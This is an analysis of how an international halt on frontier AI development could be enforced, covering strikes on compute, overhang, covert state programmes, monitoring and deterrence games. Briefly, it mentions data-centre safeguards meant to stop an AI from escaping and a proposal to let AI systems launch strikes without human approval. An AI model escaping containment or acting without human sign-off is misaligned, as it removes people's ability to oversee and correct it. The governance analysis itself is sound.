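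A 2026 simulation of military strikes on AI compute estimates how much later the United States and China could train a superintelligent model if they lost some of their chips. It starts from the effective compute a country would need to train the model. It then projects how fast software will improve and how many chips each country will have, with China's share of world compute falling from 14% to 9%. It assumes that the attacked country keeps racing and spends whatever it takes to stick to its original construction plans.

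Destroying existing data centres causes little delay. Even if an attacker destroys 90% of a country's chips, companies soon replace them, because on current trends more new chips are made each year than the year before. The longest delay from attacking the chip supply chain is nearly ten times the longest delay from bombing data centres. Fewer than a dozen leading plants make and package advanced chips, and without them more than 90% of new compute would probably disappear for years.

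Attacks on factories work best early, when most of the chips a country will need don't exist yet. By the time models are visibly dangerous, the country already has most of those chips. A combined attack on data centres and factories stays effective for longer, because the country then needs new chips to replace the ones it lost. The most effective campaign in the simulation destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of all new compute every month, but no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. Overall, delays range from roughly one to five years.

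The attacked country can also recover much of the lost time by pooling its surviving chips. In the simulation, its government can give nine-tenths of them to the country's leading lab, which uses all of its share for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack. After a weaker attack, the leading lab can even end up with more research compute than it would have had in peacetime.

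Two of these results also apply to a negotiated halt, although the situation is very different. A treaty that closes chip factories early removes far more future compute than one that limits existing data centres. Chips that serve customers can also be switched to research, so a government that breaks the treaty could soon have a much larger research programme than any of its companies had before the halt.

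### The dispute over overhang

Forethought compares the chips that countries accumulate under Plan A to dry tinder for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. By its account, the deal pauses software progress from about 2030, and the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

Forethought assumes, citing the plan's creators, that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal fails in 2033, the explosion is 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal, so what would have taken a year takes two weeks. If the deal fails in 2040, the explosion is about 600 times as fast, and a year shrinks to less than a day.

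With Gan's elasticity of 0.5, the same chips would make development 10 or 100 times as fast, so it would take about five weeks or four days. Both versions extrapolate a long way. Researchers can hardly know how AI development responds to ten thousand times as much compute, and some steps may take a fixed amount of time. But even five weeks would leave governments little time to react.

Algorithms build up along with chips. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start their own intelligence explosion.

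How much this matters depends on what you expect to happen without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, building up more chips could create a new danger.

A faster restart isn't necessarily more dangerous in Gan's model. Each month that people operate a risky AI adds to the danger, so labs that pass quickly through the later stages are exposed for less time. A 12-month halt at the Automated Coder lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%, even if safety research achieves nothing. After month 12.8, the same halt raises the chance. The reduction assumes that training a stronger AI is no riskier when a lab does it quickly. If speed itself makes each step more dangerous, as people who worry about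 overhang fear, the benefit could disappear.

History provides little evidence about overhang. After the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed, the United States built warships at an extraordinary rate, and better aircraft had made its new carriers far more useful than older ones. This resembles overhang, but the country was also fighting a world war and would have built a huge fleet in any case.

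### Plan A's threat to destroy compute

Plan A addresses the overhang through mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If China finds that the United States has broken the deal, it stops the messages and destroys the American data centres, and the United States can do the same to China. Chip factories and robots are also kept in special zones where the other country can destroy them, because a country that cheated could otherwise rebuild quickly.

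The AI Futures Project proposed this because it shares the worry that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. It considers this risk less important if only one country halts, since that halt would be short anyway.

Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy a cheating country's data centres. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would undermine the treaty. If the United States cheats and China destroys its data centres, the United States will destroy China's in return, so China may prefer to join the race. By 2040 the losses would include most of the physical economy, and a few days of hesitation might give the cheating country enough time to finish.

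China would have another reason to hesitate. Under the plan, each country keeps its pre-deal chips in storage, where they are safe from attack. If both sides destroyed everything else, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 1.75 back to 10, and China would lose the eight months it had gained. The threat is therefore more believable from the United States. Forethought suggests that the two countries could let highly reliable AI systems carry out the strikes without human approval, which would remove the hesitation but also the chance to correct a false alarm.

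*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects instead that the deal has no real procedures for making decisions. It accepts that the plan explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute if it was willing to lose its own.

Forethought leans towards instead banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly under supervision. There would be much less unused compute if the deal failed. In Gan's terms, this combines further limits on research with the chip ban that stretches the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI from 18 months to almost 32. It would also keep the compute ratio about the same, so the United States would avoid the loss of lead under Plan A. It would be easier to reverse too, because governments can allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy data centres and factories that people had come to depend on.

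Forethought isn't sure this would be safer. Developers can use extra compute to run large models that reason in readable text, whereas software improvements may lead to models whose reasoning people can't follow. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so a secret project could steal the better algorithms and run them on the chips it already has.

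## How much progress could a covert programme make during a halt?

A covert programme's progress depends on how many chips are outside control, how many useful ideas it gets from outside, and how long it runs. The programme considered here uses only hidden chips. A country could also switch its declared data centres back to research, which would be much faster but much easier to detect.

### How many chips escape control

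In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how hard a treaty would be to enforce if dangerous AI came to need fewer and fewer chips. They expect governments to keep control of the chips they already monitor, because inspectors can cut the power to a whole building, and to keep track of new chips, because only a handful of companies can make advanced ones. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding existing chips that nobody declared. If they are right, a covert programme has the most compute on the day the treaty starts and can't add much later.

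Public information can't rule out a large number of hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could trace more, because they can demand sales records and send inspectors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is similarly optimistic in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, because he says about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

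The record of export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. But smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden, and many of these may be in ordinary data centres that China would declare under a treaty.

Plan A also estimates how much AI compute China could secretly set aside if it started a year before the deal. The estimate is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, with 80% confidence, assuming that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the programme later.

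### Plan A's covert branch

One branch of the Plan A scenario follows a secret Chinese programme with about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that is used for AI research, so the programme has 0.5% as much compute as everyone else's research. It would still be enormous by present standards, with more than two-fifths of the capacity of the largest data centre in November 2026, on Epoch AI's figures.

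One reader calculated that this programme would reach TED-AI in 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The pause takes effect around 2030, when an unrestrained race would have been about a year away from superintelligence. The reader was baffled that the programme would need more than ten years to do that year's work, especially when Plan A makes companies publish nearly all their research.

Plan A's creators replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and the covert programme has very little of it. They accepted that leaked algorithms would help. Plan A tries to limit progress in algorithms and get most of its permitted progress from larger training runs, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret programmes.

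The reader also suspected that the United States would have no lead left by the end of the pause. The creators disagreed, saying that by 2040 better verification technology would make them very confident that no covert programme existed. Their reply addresses a lead lost to cheating, but not the lead that the United States gives up by accepting a common ceiling.

### From a share of compute to months of progress

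A simple formula shows whether more than ten years is plausible. Suppose a covert programme has a share *f* of the compute that frontier research used before the halt. If the two make equally good use of their chips, then

*covert speed / frontier speed before the halt = f^(research elasticity)*

The table applies this to the programme in Plan A, with *f* = 0.5%. Progress is measured in months of work at the frontier's pre-halt speed. The elasticity of 0.5 comes from Gan, and the modified AI Futures Model implies 0.78.

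| Research elasticity | Covert speed | Progress in 24 months | Progress in 60 months | Time to do one year's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 4.9 months | 12.2 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 7% | 1.7 months | 4.2 months | 14 years |
| 0.78 | 1.6% | 0.4 months | 1.0 month | 62 years |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1 months | 0.3 months | 200 years |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a programme that started in 2030 would finish one year's work in 2044, the date the reader found strange. The match is partly luck, since the formula leaves out leaked algorithms, but it shows that the date isn't absurd. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same programme would finish in 2035, the year Plan A's full halt begins.

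The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much research depends on compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that nobody has publicly established this for frontier labs, and that researchers who have studied the question disagree. This dependence also affects the overhang, because the more research depends on compute, the slower a covert programme is but the faster the restart. An estimate that assumes the worst case for both, or the best case for both, is therefore inconsistent.

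A covert programme's progress also depends on the number of hidden chips. The next table keeps the elasticity at 0.5 and compares the branch's 500,000 H100e with the median estimate of 1.5 million and with the 3 million that would be missing if governments traced 98.5% of the world's chips.

| Hidden compute | Share of research compute | Covert speed | Progress in 60 months | Time to do one year's work |
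|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 0.5% | 7% | 4.2 months | 14 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1.5% | 12% | 7.3 months | 8 years |
| 3 million H100e | 3% | 17% | 10.4 months | 6 years |

Astral Codex Ten reports that an intelligence explosion on the missing 1.5% of the world's compute would take "somewhere north of a decade". If one year's work remains, the formula gives more than a decade only when the elasticity is above about 0.66.

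A covert programme may be slower than this because its stock of chips is fixed. Under Gan's law, a year of open racing produces as much progress as 17.3 months of research with a fixed stock. A programme with 500,000 H100e would then need 20 years rather than 14 to match that year, and one with 3 million would need a little over eight. Hidden chips also wear out. If half of them failed over five years, the smaller programme would make 3.6 months of progress in that time instead of 4.2.

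### The distance left to cover

A covert programme is much more dangerous if the halt starts late, because it has less work left to do. At 7% of normal speed, it needs 14 years to do one year's work but only three and a half years to do three months' work. One of Plan A's creators says covert programmes are much more worrying if the deal starts at the Automated Coder milestone or later. In Plan A, the deal starts about a year before that milestone, and they would prefer it to start even earlier.

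Plan A also lets the most capable legal models keep improving, which could leave a cheating country with less progress to make in secret. By the mid-2030s, companies in several countries have models at the level of TED-AI, but the covert programme in the branch doesn't reach that level until 2043. The reader asked why the programme would have to start from weaker models when such AI was already everywhere, and the argument about compute doesn't fully explain this. If China could copy the weights of a Chinese company's model to its secret site in 2035, it would save eight years. By the branch's dates, superintelligence would then be only about a year away.

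The plan does have protections against this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitored data centres have network connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves. These measures are mainly meant to stop an AI from escaping. To keep the covert programme on its slow schedule, they would also have to be effective against the data centre's host government.

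Kokotajlo argues more generally that if hidden chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with vastly more compute, could do it in a few months. On this argument, anyone who fears that a small programme could succeed quickly should worry even more about a world without a treaty. The formula gives a similar result. With an elasticity of 0.5, work that takes a covert programme two years on 0.5% of the compute would take an open race less than two months.

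This is a good argument for a halt over a race, but a halt would still be vulnerable to cheating. If research really needs so little compute, the treaty could fail within two years. Kokotajlo accepts that a covert programme could do a great deal over decades. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he claims only that it would be too small to pose much of a threat within a couple of years.

### Ideas from outside

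So far we have assumed that the covert programme does all its own research, but in practice it can also use whatever others publish or leak. Some ideas are easy to copy, such as a new model architecture or a better optimisation method. Huge libraries of training environments are harder to copy, as is software that engineers design together with particular chips.

A rough way to account for leaked ideas is to treat better algorithms as extra chips. Earlier estimates of compute growth imply that algorithmic progress multiplies each chip's productivity by about 2.6 every year. The table shows the effect on the programme with 500,000 H100e, at an elasticity of 0.5, if it gets all outside algorithmic progress immediately.

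| Algorithmic progress outside, compared with normal | Covert progress in 24 months | Covert progress in 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 months | 4.2 months |
| A tenth | 1.8 months | 4.8 months |
| A third | 2.0 months | 6.5 months |
| Normal speed | 2.8 months | 17.6 months |

Leaks make little difference to a covert programme during a two-year halt, but over five years they can quadruple what it achieves. A halt that stops large training runs but leaves algorithm research unrestricted would gradually lose its effect, even if inspectors missed no more chips.

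Hardware also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per watt increases about 1.6-fold a year. If a programme with a fixed supply of electricity could always replace its chips with the newest ones, in five years it would make about eight months of progress rather than 4.2. A treaty that tracks every new chip should prevent this.

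The most worrying possibility is a much more efficient way for AI to learn. In the formula, a method that made compute 200 times as productive would bring the programme in the branch up to the speed the frontier had before the halt, whatever the elasticity. Normal progress in algorithms would take about five and a half years to produce that gain, but a breakthrough could come suddenly. One critic of Plan A expects researchers to find and publish such a method because the plan regulates giant computing clusters and requires openness about ideas. Plan A's defenders reply that companies would have less reason to look for one, since they could no longer profit from keeping it to themselves.

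### Can governments restrict research?

Chip controls alone won't stop people from inventing better algorithms. Scher, who works at MIRI, cites a study of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to produce about half of those innovations. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

However, small experiments are often misleading, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most valuable innovations show their full benefit only at scale. This is a serious obstacle for a few academics with a rack of chips, but a state programme with 500,000 H100e could test almost any idea at scale. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the programme could do about 5 × 10^26 operations in a month, more than a hundred times what it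 took to train DeepSeek-R1.

Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research. Most of them would probably stop if the work became a crime, and investors would withdraw their money. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If algorithmic progress fell in proportion, leaks would add at most about half a month to what the covert programme achieves in five years, but progress may well fall proportionally less than effort. Another guess from MIRI is that algorithmic progress would continue at about a third of its present speed if the 500 most important researchers stopped.

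Scher lists 28 possible measures for checking whether people comply. Governments could reward whistleblowers, interview researchers and place permanent auditors inside AI companies, as the United States has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Software could screen companies' code for forbidden research and report only violations, so inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Some of these measures aren't ready to use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable.

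Enforcing a halt gets harder when AI does the research. A government can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, so a covert programme would no longer have to recruit many scarce experts. AI systems are also harder to find than human researchers, especially if they run on consumer hardware. However, governments could monitor AI systems more intensively than people, with fewer legal and moral objections.

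### MIRI's answer to the cheating objection

MIRI's researchers doubt a common objection to their proposed agreement, that China would sign it and then build superintelligence in secret. They admit that some chips and some research would escape control, but they think too little would escape for a serious programme. They also expect governments that saw superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival to enforce the rules harshly. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could end with the destruction of a country's AI infrastructure.

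One of them guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would go unmonitored. The top of that range equals the size of the covert programme in Plan A, but the MIRI agreement would ideally start sooner, when the world has fewer chips. If frontier research used 10 million H100e before the halt, instead of the 100 million in Plan A, the hidden chips would equal between 0.1% and 5% of that compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the programme would make between 2 and 13 months of progress in five years. Inspectors would therefore need to find a larger share of the chips in an early halt to keep a covert programme equally slow, but the programme would start much further from any dangerous capability.

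MIRI also wants inspectors to review the code for any training run above 10^22 operations and compare it with a list of approved methods. A covert programme would then be unable to test new methods at scale on monitored chips, so it would have to use its hidden chips, which it also needs for all its other work.

The length of the halt is a bigger problem for MIRI's agreement than for Plan A, because MIRI's could last for decades. Even at 7% of normal speed, a covert programme would make 17 months of normal progress in 20 years. One of Plan A's creators argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where everyone has very capable AI, but might give it a large one if the rest of the world had stopped. A critic replies that the chips would probably wear out after about five years, and that a country without robots or advanced industry could hardly turn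 a secret AI into military power before others noticed. The point about chips wearing out is the stronger one if the treaty does cut off replacements.

MIRI has considered running a closely supervised "shadow" programme with as many chips as a covert programme might have, to learn how much progress the covert one could make. This would replace guesses about elasticity with evidence. But it would mean deliberately developing the AI that the agreement is meant to prevent, and the MIRI researcher who discusses the idea is undecided about it.

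### Falling costs and countries outside the agreement

A halt must also deal with people who only want to reproduce capabilities that leading developers have already achieved. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models this problem. Each government, company or group in the model compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of getting it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, that cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth having, and enforcement may eventually cost more than governments can sustain.

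To take an invented example, if the cost falls fourfold a year, a capability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in five years. If a halt on research slows the fall to twofold a year, it will still cost about $31 million. A group that could raise $1 million by itself might need a rich backer to raise $31 million.

Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar measures give governments a limited amount of time. Governments can extend it by choosing enforcement methods whose cost doesn't rise much as the number of actors grows. They should use the time to secure the other inputs an attacker would need to cause harm with AI, since those may stay scarce after the models have become cheap.

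The model applies most directly to capabilities that already exist. Under a freeze, nobody has demonstrated the next level of capability, so a covert programme has to work out for itself what is possible and how to do it. Under Plan A, companies demonstrate AI at the level of top human experts years before the restart and publish their research on how they did it.

Countries that refuse to sign may be a larger problem than hidden chips, because they can openly use all their compute for research. Astral Codex Ten says that under Plan A, other countries would join as observers with little real say and follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. The blog calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI.

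The AI Futures Project's figures for 2024 leave about 10% of the world's advanced AI chips outside the two countries. If half of the world's compute was used for AI research before the halt, a country with 1% of the total could have 2% as much research compute as the world had before the halt. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula implies that this country would make 3.4 months of progress in two years and 8.5 months in five. If all the outside countries pooled their chips, they would need a little over two years to make 12 months of progress.

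Such a large pool is unlikely because the chips are spread over many countries and some presumably belong to American companies. Most of these countries also have few people who know how to build frontier models. But even the smaller example is faster than Plan A's covert programme, so signatories would need to control chips abroad as well as their own.

Countries in the agreement could at least stop outsiders from getting many more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that would by default refuse exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to any country outside the agreement. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Without access to these suppliers, such a country would be limited to roughly the chips it had when the halt began.

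A reader asked MIRI how its agreement would stop a drug cartel from buying up idle chips and hiring AI researchers. A member of MIRI's team replied that few chips would be idle, because companies could still use them to run existing models. The team member also said that governments would treat smuggling to cartels much as they treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and that most researchers would face strong social pressure not to join. These answers are plausible for a cartel. A government outside the agreement is harder to deter, since it can offer researchers legal jobs and already owns its chips.

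## How quickly must cheating be detected and answered?

If one country breaks a halt, the other can restart its own research. Cheating therefore costs the complying country only the progress its rival makes before that restart. The complying country first has to find out, and then has to get its research going again. If the halt is due to end before then, the scheduled restart limits the damage instead. Gan defines a country's exposure accordingly:

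*exposure = detection time + restart time, or the rest of the halt if that is shorter*

The leader stays ahead if its exposure is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up, and if its research then moves at least as fast as the follower's.

A programme that uses only hidden chips leaves plenty of time to respond. At 7% of normal speed, the covert programme in Plan A would need about seven years to close a six-month lead through its own research. Gan considers a much larger violation, in which the follower secretly runs its entire normal research programme and keeps learning from the leader's existing models. The follower would need its declared data centres for this, so inspectors would be more likely to notice.

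### Why the response window shrinks

Gan's follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the halt begins, 8.6 months if it first complies for a year, and 5.7 months if it complies for two. The capability gap is the same in all three cases, but the follower has more chips the later it starts. The catch-up time falls more slowly than research capacity grows, because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

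The last two columns of the table use Gan's equations to work out how much of the gap is left when the leader restarts.

| Follower starts cheating | Catch-up time | Gap left if the leader restarts after 3 months | Gap left if the leader restarts after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 months | 66% | 39% |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 59% | 25% |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 44% | none |

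A treaty can't safely use the same response deadline for its whole duration. Suppose two countries agree to a 24-month halt and design their inspections to expose any violation within a year, which is just fast enough if the cheating starts on the first day. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

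Gan suggests a deadline that gets shorter over time, or an earlier scheduled restart. In a one-year halt, the follower could at most catch up with the leader before the leader restarted, even if nobody noticed the cheating. In a two-year halt, a follower that started cheating after about month 16 would not have time to overtake the leader. In both cases, the leader could still lose much of its lead.

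The window shrinks only because compute grows. If neither country added any chips, Gan's follower would need about 15 months to catch up no matter when it started. A ban on new chips would therefore give inspectors more time, and would also lengthen the halt's net delay.

The window is also shorter if the follower is stronger than Gan assumes. If the follower has a fourteenth of the leader's compute, which is close to IFP's estimate for Chinese labs, the catch-up time falls from 9.1 months at the start to 5.9 after a year and 3.6 after two.

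### Why a country might comply

Detecting a violation in time helps only if the prospect of being caught deters cheating. Gan models this as a game in which two governments each decide, at a review date, whether to comply or secretly advance. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and strategic control is worth another 4. If only one government advances, it gets all the control; otherwise they share it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and halting reduces it by 0.2.

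| Outcome for one government | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both complied.

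Monitoring changes the value of cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat within the response window, the other government restarts and both end up in the race. It has good reason to restart, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheating government therefore gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it doesn't. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating pays only if the chance of escape is above

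*(2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 68%*

Suppose monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month against a country that is cheating. The chance of escaping for a whole window of *w* months is then e^(−m × w). To bring it down to 68%, *m × w* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan uses this number as a measure of how tempting it is to break out. The monitoring needed to deter cheating is

*m = 0.383 / w*

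With a 12-month window, this is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster.

Each government will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27 × *m* in the example, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month (one every 18 months). At that intensity, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

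| Date in the halt | Response window | Average time to a finding that deters cheating | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| Month 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. Gan's example is a planned 36-month halt, so the agreement would stop being worthwhile about halfway through. Plan A's full halt is supposed to last 60 months.

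### What moves the date

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last date when both governments would pay for enough monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
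| Both do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Follower has a fourteenth of the leader's compute | month 8.0 |
| Follower has a sixth of the leader's compute | month 2.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement effectively lasts for the whole halt, because after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither government would pay for enough monitoring even on the first day.

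The main example assumes that the leader can restart instantly. Each month the restart takes makes the last date about four months earlier, because it shortens the window on every date.

Matched safety research means the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month halt by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the game, lowering the risk when both comply from 10% to 6.8%. Complying becomes more attractive, so each government is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.4 months. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer than in the main example if this added less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

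The rows about the follower's compute matter most for the United States and China. Based on the compute ratio between their labs, an agreement on Gan's terms would last about eight months rather than 19.

The equal split of control is also doubtful. A leader with more compute would probably expect to win more than half of a contested race, which makes a race worse for the follower. In Gan's game, complying also becomes worth less to the follower, because it gets a smaller share of control if both sides comply. A successful breakout would still bring it full control, so it has more reason to cheat. If the leader's share is 55%, the last date falls to month 10.8, and at 60% it falls to month 2.9.

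The United States, as the leader, can also cheat. Gan fixes the follower's response time at 12 months, but growing compute would also speed up a secret American programme. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the United States a decisive advantage, the agreement ends at month 12.4 because the United States is tempted to cheat.

An agreement is even harder to enforce between two countries at the same level, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead. Monitoring can't prevent that. Under a common ceiling, the countries would be in this position once the follower caught up, and an agreement could then work only if a small advantage weren't decisive. If they also had equal compute, the agreement would last until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage required 12 months of progress, but it could never start if six months were enough.

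### A deterred country could still succeed

In this game, cheating is deterred when it isn't worth the risk, even if it would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that misjudged its rival's payoffs could easily lose its lead.

At the start of the halt, even the most monitoring governments would pay for leaves a 51% chance that a breakout succeeds. To reduce that chance to 10%, inspectors would need to find a violation within about five months on average. In Gan's example, that would cost each government 5.2, more than three times what it gains from complying.

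In the game, a finding is also equally useful on any day within the window. If inspectors catch the follower one day before it draws level, the leader will have lost nearly its whole lead, but in the game it still gets back the same contested race it would have had at the start. The gap table is a better guide to what a late finding is worth, and it suggests that governments should aim to respond well before the window closes.

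### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also a chosen number, and halving or doubling it moves the result between an agreement that lasts almost the whole halt and no agreement. This cost covers only resources, although governments may worry more about the secrets inspectors could learn. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking window is better supported, because it depends only on compute growth and the follower's ability to use it.

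The risks in the game are also milder than those in Gan's simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed 36-month halt only 2.3%. At those odds, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. With these risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

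If AI is much less dangerous, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but avoiding a race is worth less. When full-speed development by one country has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Even with enough monitoring, both countries might race, because racing is the best response for each if it expects the other to cheat. Gan shows that cooperation is possible under certain conditions, but can't show that governments would choose it.

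Another assumption is that losing the lead temporarily is decisive. Gan's weak follower would reach TED-AI second even if the leader waited the full 36 months, so if only arriving first matters, it has nothing to gain from cheating. A follower with more compute might arrive first. A temporary lead could also be valuable if a country can use it before either side reaches TED-AI.

Gan's game covers one review date at a time and assumes that every finding is public and true. Repeated reviews could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats would lose the benefits of future agreements. False alarms would make cooperation harder, because a government that restarted over a mistaken finding would itself be ending the halt. Governments would probably want strong evidence before restarting, and collecting it takes up part of the response window.

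### Breakout time and the Iran deal

A proposal from September 2026 instead measures the time to respond by breakout time, an idea borrowed from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to a dangerous capability. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons.

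Gan's window ends when the cheat overtakes its rival. Breakout time ends when anyone reaches the dangerous level, so it is more useful to a government worried mainly about the capability itself. It also applies to the leader, which starts closest to that level.

The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. The aim is to be confident of having one real year, since governments are slow and nobody can predict AI progress precisely. If the estimate were three years and the true figure were one, there would still be time to act, but an estimate of one year could turn out to be four months.

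This target is hard to meet. In September, the author thought AI capable of fully improving itself was one or two years away. A freeze at the current frontier would therefore be too late, so the author would destroy the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. Even this would gain limited time, because anyone can keep a copy of the best open-weight models, which the author puts six to eight months behind the frontier.

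Governments could lengthen the breakout time further by reducing the number of chips a cheat could use. At Gan's research elasticity of 0.5, a team with a quarter of the compute would need twice as long. The proposal would let the authority in charge adjust the two limits together, allowing fewer chips if it permits stronger models. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could lower either limit.

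It would have to keep adjusting them if compute continued to grow. By Gan's law, a breakout time of two years falls to 16 months after one year of normal chip buying, and to less than ten months after two.

The comparison with Iran has limits. Progress in AI speeds up further progress, so the last stretch before the dangerous level is likely to be the fastest. Iran also had no bomb when it signed, whereas the world already has millions of AI chips that nobody fully tracks. The Iran deal later broke down. The author blames political pressures rather than the one-year rule, but a halt would face them too.

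### Can inspectors detect cheating in time?

Researchers have mostly asked whether inspectors could detect a violation, and much less often how many months detection would take. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how countries use thousands of AI chips over several months. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record the data that passes between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

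The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. This favours inspectors in Gan's case, because a country would need many people to run its entire research programme in secret. Baker and colleagues think that countries could probably get around the technical methods until researchers substantially improve them.

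*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a similar conclusion. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres, and a register of chips would take less than a year. Chips that report their own location would take two to four years. A secure processor that checks what an AI chip is doing, and disables it if someone tampers with it, would take two to five years. These estimates date from late 2024, and most were made with low confidence. They assume that governments treat the problem as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

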